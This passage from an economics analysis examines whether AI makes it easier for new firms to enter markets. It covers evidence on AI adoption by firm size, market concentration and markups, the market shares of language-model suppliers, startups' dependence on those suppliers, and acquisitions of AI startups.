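| Firms don't compete on quality | 10 | 20 | 1,000 to 500 |
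| 159 percent | 5.4 | 6.3 | 1,860 to 1,580 |
| 21 percent | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3,930 to 3,850 |

In the last row, improving the product is relatively cheap, so every firm has to keep up with its rivals. Each spends about $14.5 million on quality whatever the setup cost. The $750,000 that AI saves is about 5 percent of the cost of competing, so almost no new firms can enter.

AI could also make quality cheaper to produce, for example by writing code for new features. In this model, that doesn't help entrants. If every level of quality costs half as much, each firm still spends the same amount, and the products in the last row become about 41 percent better. Customers gain even though the market is as concentrated as before. Ford and Stern likewise found that as a market grows, quality generally rises far more than enough to offset higher prices.

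Local bookkeepers are probably close to the first row, since a bookkeeper can't win a whole city by spending millions on a better service. Consumer apps and software are closer to the last row, because a company can sell one improved product to everyone. Cheap entry should therefore spread sales most widely in trades where customers choose among small local suppliers.

### Concentration among firms that use AI

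Before generative AI, large companies gained the most from AI. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used résumés and job adverts to measure the share of AI workers at publicly listed American companies. From 2010 to 2018, a one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with about 20 percent more sales, and the association was much stronger among companies that were already large.

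Concentration rose too. Across 275 industries, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI workers was associated with an increase of about 120 points in the HHI and 1.4 percentage points in the largest company's market share. Babina and colleagues argue that big companies had more data to train on and used AI to develop more products. They found no sign that AI cut costs. The estimates are only borderline significant after controls, and industries that invested in AI may have differed in other ways. These companies also hired specialists to build prediction systems, a very different use of AI from a founder subscribing to a chatbot.

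The link between demand for AI skills and market concentration seems to have disappeared after 2018. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) examines the share of each industry's job adverts that ask for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, a one-standard-deviation rise in that share went with an HHI about 30 percent higher. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was less than 1 percent, with a margin of error from about −7 to +9 percent, so a difference as large as the earlier one is very unlikely.

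Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which using AI has a fixed cost. At first only large firms can justify paying it, so better AI lets them cut costs and take sales from smaller rivals. Later, AI becomes cheap enough for smaller firms, which win back some of those sales. In the model, concentration starts falling when about 15 percent of firms use AI. About 18 percent of American firms already do, so they expect further adoption to lower concentration.

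This is weaker evidence that AI helps new firms than it sounds. The number of firms that make goods is fixed in the model, so the "entry" that lowers concentration is existing small firms starting to use AI, not people founding new ones. The data cover listed companies, and a measure of AI use based on job adverts misses a five-person firm that only buys AI subscriptions.

Competition didn't clearly get tougher either. In both periods, industries that hired more AI workers had larger increases in markups, the gap between prices and costs. The increase was about 5 percent in the first period and 4 percent in the second. If AI cuts a firm's costs and the firm keeps part of the saving, its markup rises even if its market share doesn't.

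Other studies have found mixed results. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found that adopting older, non-generative AI was not associated with significant increases in market power, but patenting AI inventions was associated with faster markup growth. Firooz and colleagues report that Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024) linked AI adoption in China to higher concentration.

The number of startups and market concentration can also rise together. After Amazon launched its cloud service in 2006, investors funded nearly twice as many web startups. Yet Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026, summarised by Firooz and colleagues) found that cheaper computing helped large, data-rich firms most and raised concentration, while better tools for processing raw data, such as language models, helped smaller firms more and lowered concentration. If both findings are right, the cheap compute and capable models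 that startups are getting today have opposite effects on concentration.

### Who is adopting AI now

Large firms still use AI more than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it in spring 2026, compared with under 20 percent of firms with four or fewer. Between December and May, use rose only among firms with at least 20 employees. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows a similar gap in August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

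These rates are much higher than the 8.2 percent reported for the smallest employer firms in the year to August 2025, but part of the increase probably comes from a broader survey question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and it now asks about AI used in any business function.

A yes-or-no answer may also hide how much a firm uses AI. In the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Firms that used it more widely tended to perform better commercially, which could be because AI helped them or because successful firms had more money and staff to try it.

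*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that younger firms were more likely to use AI than older firms of the same size and industry. Its data came from 2017, when fewer than 6 percent of American firms used AI but most of those with more than 5,000 employees did. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, also found higher use at younger firms.

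New firms are paying for AI sooner than they used to. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments by 4.6 million small businesses with accounts at the bank. Of those that appeared in 2025, 6.5 percent paid for an AI service in their first month, compared with 1.6 percent of those that appeared in 2023. The 2025 group took six months to reach 10 percent, while the 2019 group took more than six years. The figures leave out free tools, so actual use was higher.

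A new firm that uses AI from its first day has no old routines to reorganise, but this advantage lasts only until older rivals catch up. Nine in ten respondents to the executive survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. If they are right, AI has so far helped few established firms drive out rivals and few young firms overtake older ones.

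The advantage may shift back to older firms as they learn to use AI. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) found that AI investment has recently been associated with productivity growth, unlike in the previous decade. They trace the gains to knowledge that firms build by using AI in their own work, which a founder can't buy with a subscription.

### The companies that supply the models

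Training large models is a clear example of Sutton's escalation. The cost of training the leading models keeps rising, and a developer that stops spending soon has an outdated model.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why the market for AI models could have few suppliers. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while each use costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving the model costs $1 per million tokens. A developer that sells a quadrillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million, while one that sells a tenth as many averages $11. One model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so a developer can spread its training cost over many markets.

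But Korinek and Vipra described competition in late 2024 as fierce. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead a year earlier. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons of answers, users preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked developer's only about 58 percent of the time. When products are that similar, customers choose on price, and Korinek and Vipra note that prices barely seemed to cover the cost of serving customers.

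Prices that low can't last if developers have to pay for training out of sales. In the example above, a developer that charges $1 per million tokens never recovers the $1 billion it spent on training. Unless investors keep covering the loss, some developers will eventually have to leave or prices will have to rise. A market with fierce competition now could therefore become concentrated later.

The most recent market share figures come from surveys of mostly large companies, and they disagree. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, including Microsoft's products built on them. In early 2026, executives at 100 of the world's largest companies expected OpenAI to receive 53 percent of their spending on models that year and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each, according to The Decoder. Those shares give an HHI of about 3,500, higher than it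 would be if three equal firms split the whole market.

That survey came from the venture firm a16z, which invests in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic according to AI CERTs' *Evolving LLM Market*, got a very different result in mid-2025. Heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that Menlo put Anthropic first with 32 percent of business use and OpenAI second with 25 percent. Since no other supplier could then have more than 25 percent, the HHI would be between about 1,650 and 2,600.

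A third survey, by Enterprise Technology Research, measures the share of companies that use each supplier and plan to continue. In March 2026, that share was 56 percent for OpenAI, 48 percent for Anthropic and 40 percent for Google, according to SaaStr. Anthropic's share had been 21 percent a year earlier. These early-2026 figures probably understate Anthropic's current position, because its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025.

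In all three surveys, a few companies supply most large businesses, but the ranking of those suppliers changes fast. Menlo's figures include some financially successful AI startups, but none of the surveys covers the typical new or small firm.

### How dependence could bring the barrier back

A startup that builds on someone else's model avoids the cost of training but depends on its supplier. That dependence matters most for firms that sell AI products, whereas a plumber who uses a chatbot for quotes could go back to writing them by hand.

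The supplier could raise its price. In the earlier example of a startup that sells an AI product for $20 a month, an increase in compute costs from $5 to $10 per customer added $24,000 to the capital it needed to start.

A supplier that sells a rival product can do more damage. Suppose the same startup has fixed costs of $12,000 a month and pays $10 of compute per customer. The supplier can serve customers for less than it charges the startup, and it offers a similar product for $12. If the startup matches that price, it has $2 per customer left after compute and needs 6,000 customers to break even instead of 1,200. At 100 new customers a month, its shortfall grows from $78,000 to $366,000. Cheap coding tools can't make up for that. If the supplier includes the feature free in software that customers already have, the startup may not be able to compete at any price.

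The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that suppliers could also reserve their most capable models for selected customers, which would favour large companies in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. A change in terms can be expensive for customers too, as it could be for OpenClaw users after Anthropic moved them to per-token billing.

Changing suppliers doesn't always remove the dependence, because competing models may run on the same cloud or chips, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out. According to the OECD, three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for the processors used to train and run AI. A shortage or price rise in either market would affect most model suppliers at once.

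Competition authorities have warned about the same risks. Korinek and Vipra report that in July 2024, American, British and European Union authorities issued a joint statement about concentrated control of AI's inputs, large companies extending their market power into AI, and partnerships that could weaken competition. The European Commission also stressed access to customers in its analysis, since a company that controls an operating system or office software can put its own AI in front of its users. These warnings don't show that suppliers had already shut startups out.

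### Price competition, switching and open-weight models

Suppliers of language models have so far had little power to raise prices. The OECD estimates that the price of models of a given quality fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers grew from 9 to 47. Most of the new developers may have few customers, so a better measure of competition is the number whose models are the best available at their price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stayed in the group only a few months.

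Many companies already use more than one supplier. The three usage shares in the March 2026 survey add up to 144 percent, so at least 22 percent of companies used two or more. These companies can move work between suppliers when one raises its price. Anthropic's share more than doubled in a year, which would have been very unlikely if businesses had been locked in to their existing suppliers.

Switching is harder once a firm has adapted its data, security checks and staff training to one supplier. The OECD expects closer ties between AI agents and companies' computer systems to make it harder still. A startup can make switching easier by testing its product on a second model from the beginning, though that takes some engineering time.

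The option of switching to open-weight models also limits what suppliers can charge, even if few firms switch. Open-weight models had about 12 percent of business use at the end of 2025, and Chinese open-weight models had 1 percent, according to Menlo's figures as reported by 42neurons (*Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*).

That protection depends on developers continuing to release their models for free. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta did so with Llama partly because it earns its money from advertising and partly because it was behind and had no other way to gain influence in the market. A developer that catches up, or needs to recover its training costs, may stop. Anyone could still use the weights it had already released, but those models would fall further behind newer ones each month.

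### Whether the new firms last

There is little evidence on how long firms founded since ChatGPT survive. The University of Chicago dissertation described earlier found that new firms survived better in industries where AI helps founders more, but it didn't measure whether those firms took sales from established ones.

Extra entry can disappear quickly if a larger share of new firms fail. About a third of new American employer establishments close within two years, so about 670 of every 1,000 remain. If AI raises openings to 1,200 but two-year survival falls from 67 to 56 percent, about as many remain as before. Recent business applications don't yet show whether extra entry lasts, because official data on which ones became employers lag by years.

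Cheaper entry could make firms close sooner. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* studied 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. Once a company has built a plant it can't sell, it may as well keep producing as long as sales cover its running costs. A founder who spent $2,000 on setup has much less reason to carry on through a bad year. Chemical plants are very unlike one-person firms, but the same reasoning applies. A founder who closes early may also lose less and be able to try again.

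*Competition in the age of AI* found that AI startups attract a lot of venture capital but that large established companies frequently acquire them. Some other deals have much the same effect as an acquisition. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, and paid $650 million to license its technology, according to Korinek and Vipra.

The sale of a startup can be a success for its founders and still make the market more concentrated. If a startup with 5 percent of a market sells to a company with 30 percent, the HHI rises by 300 points, twice the product of the two shares. But investors fund startups partly in the hope of such a sale, so if authorities blocked more acquisitions, fewer startups might open.
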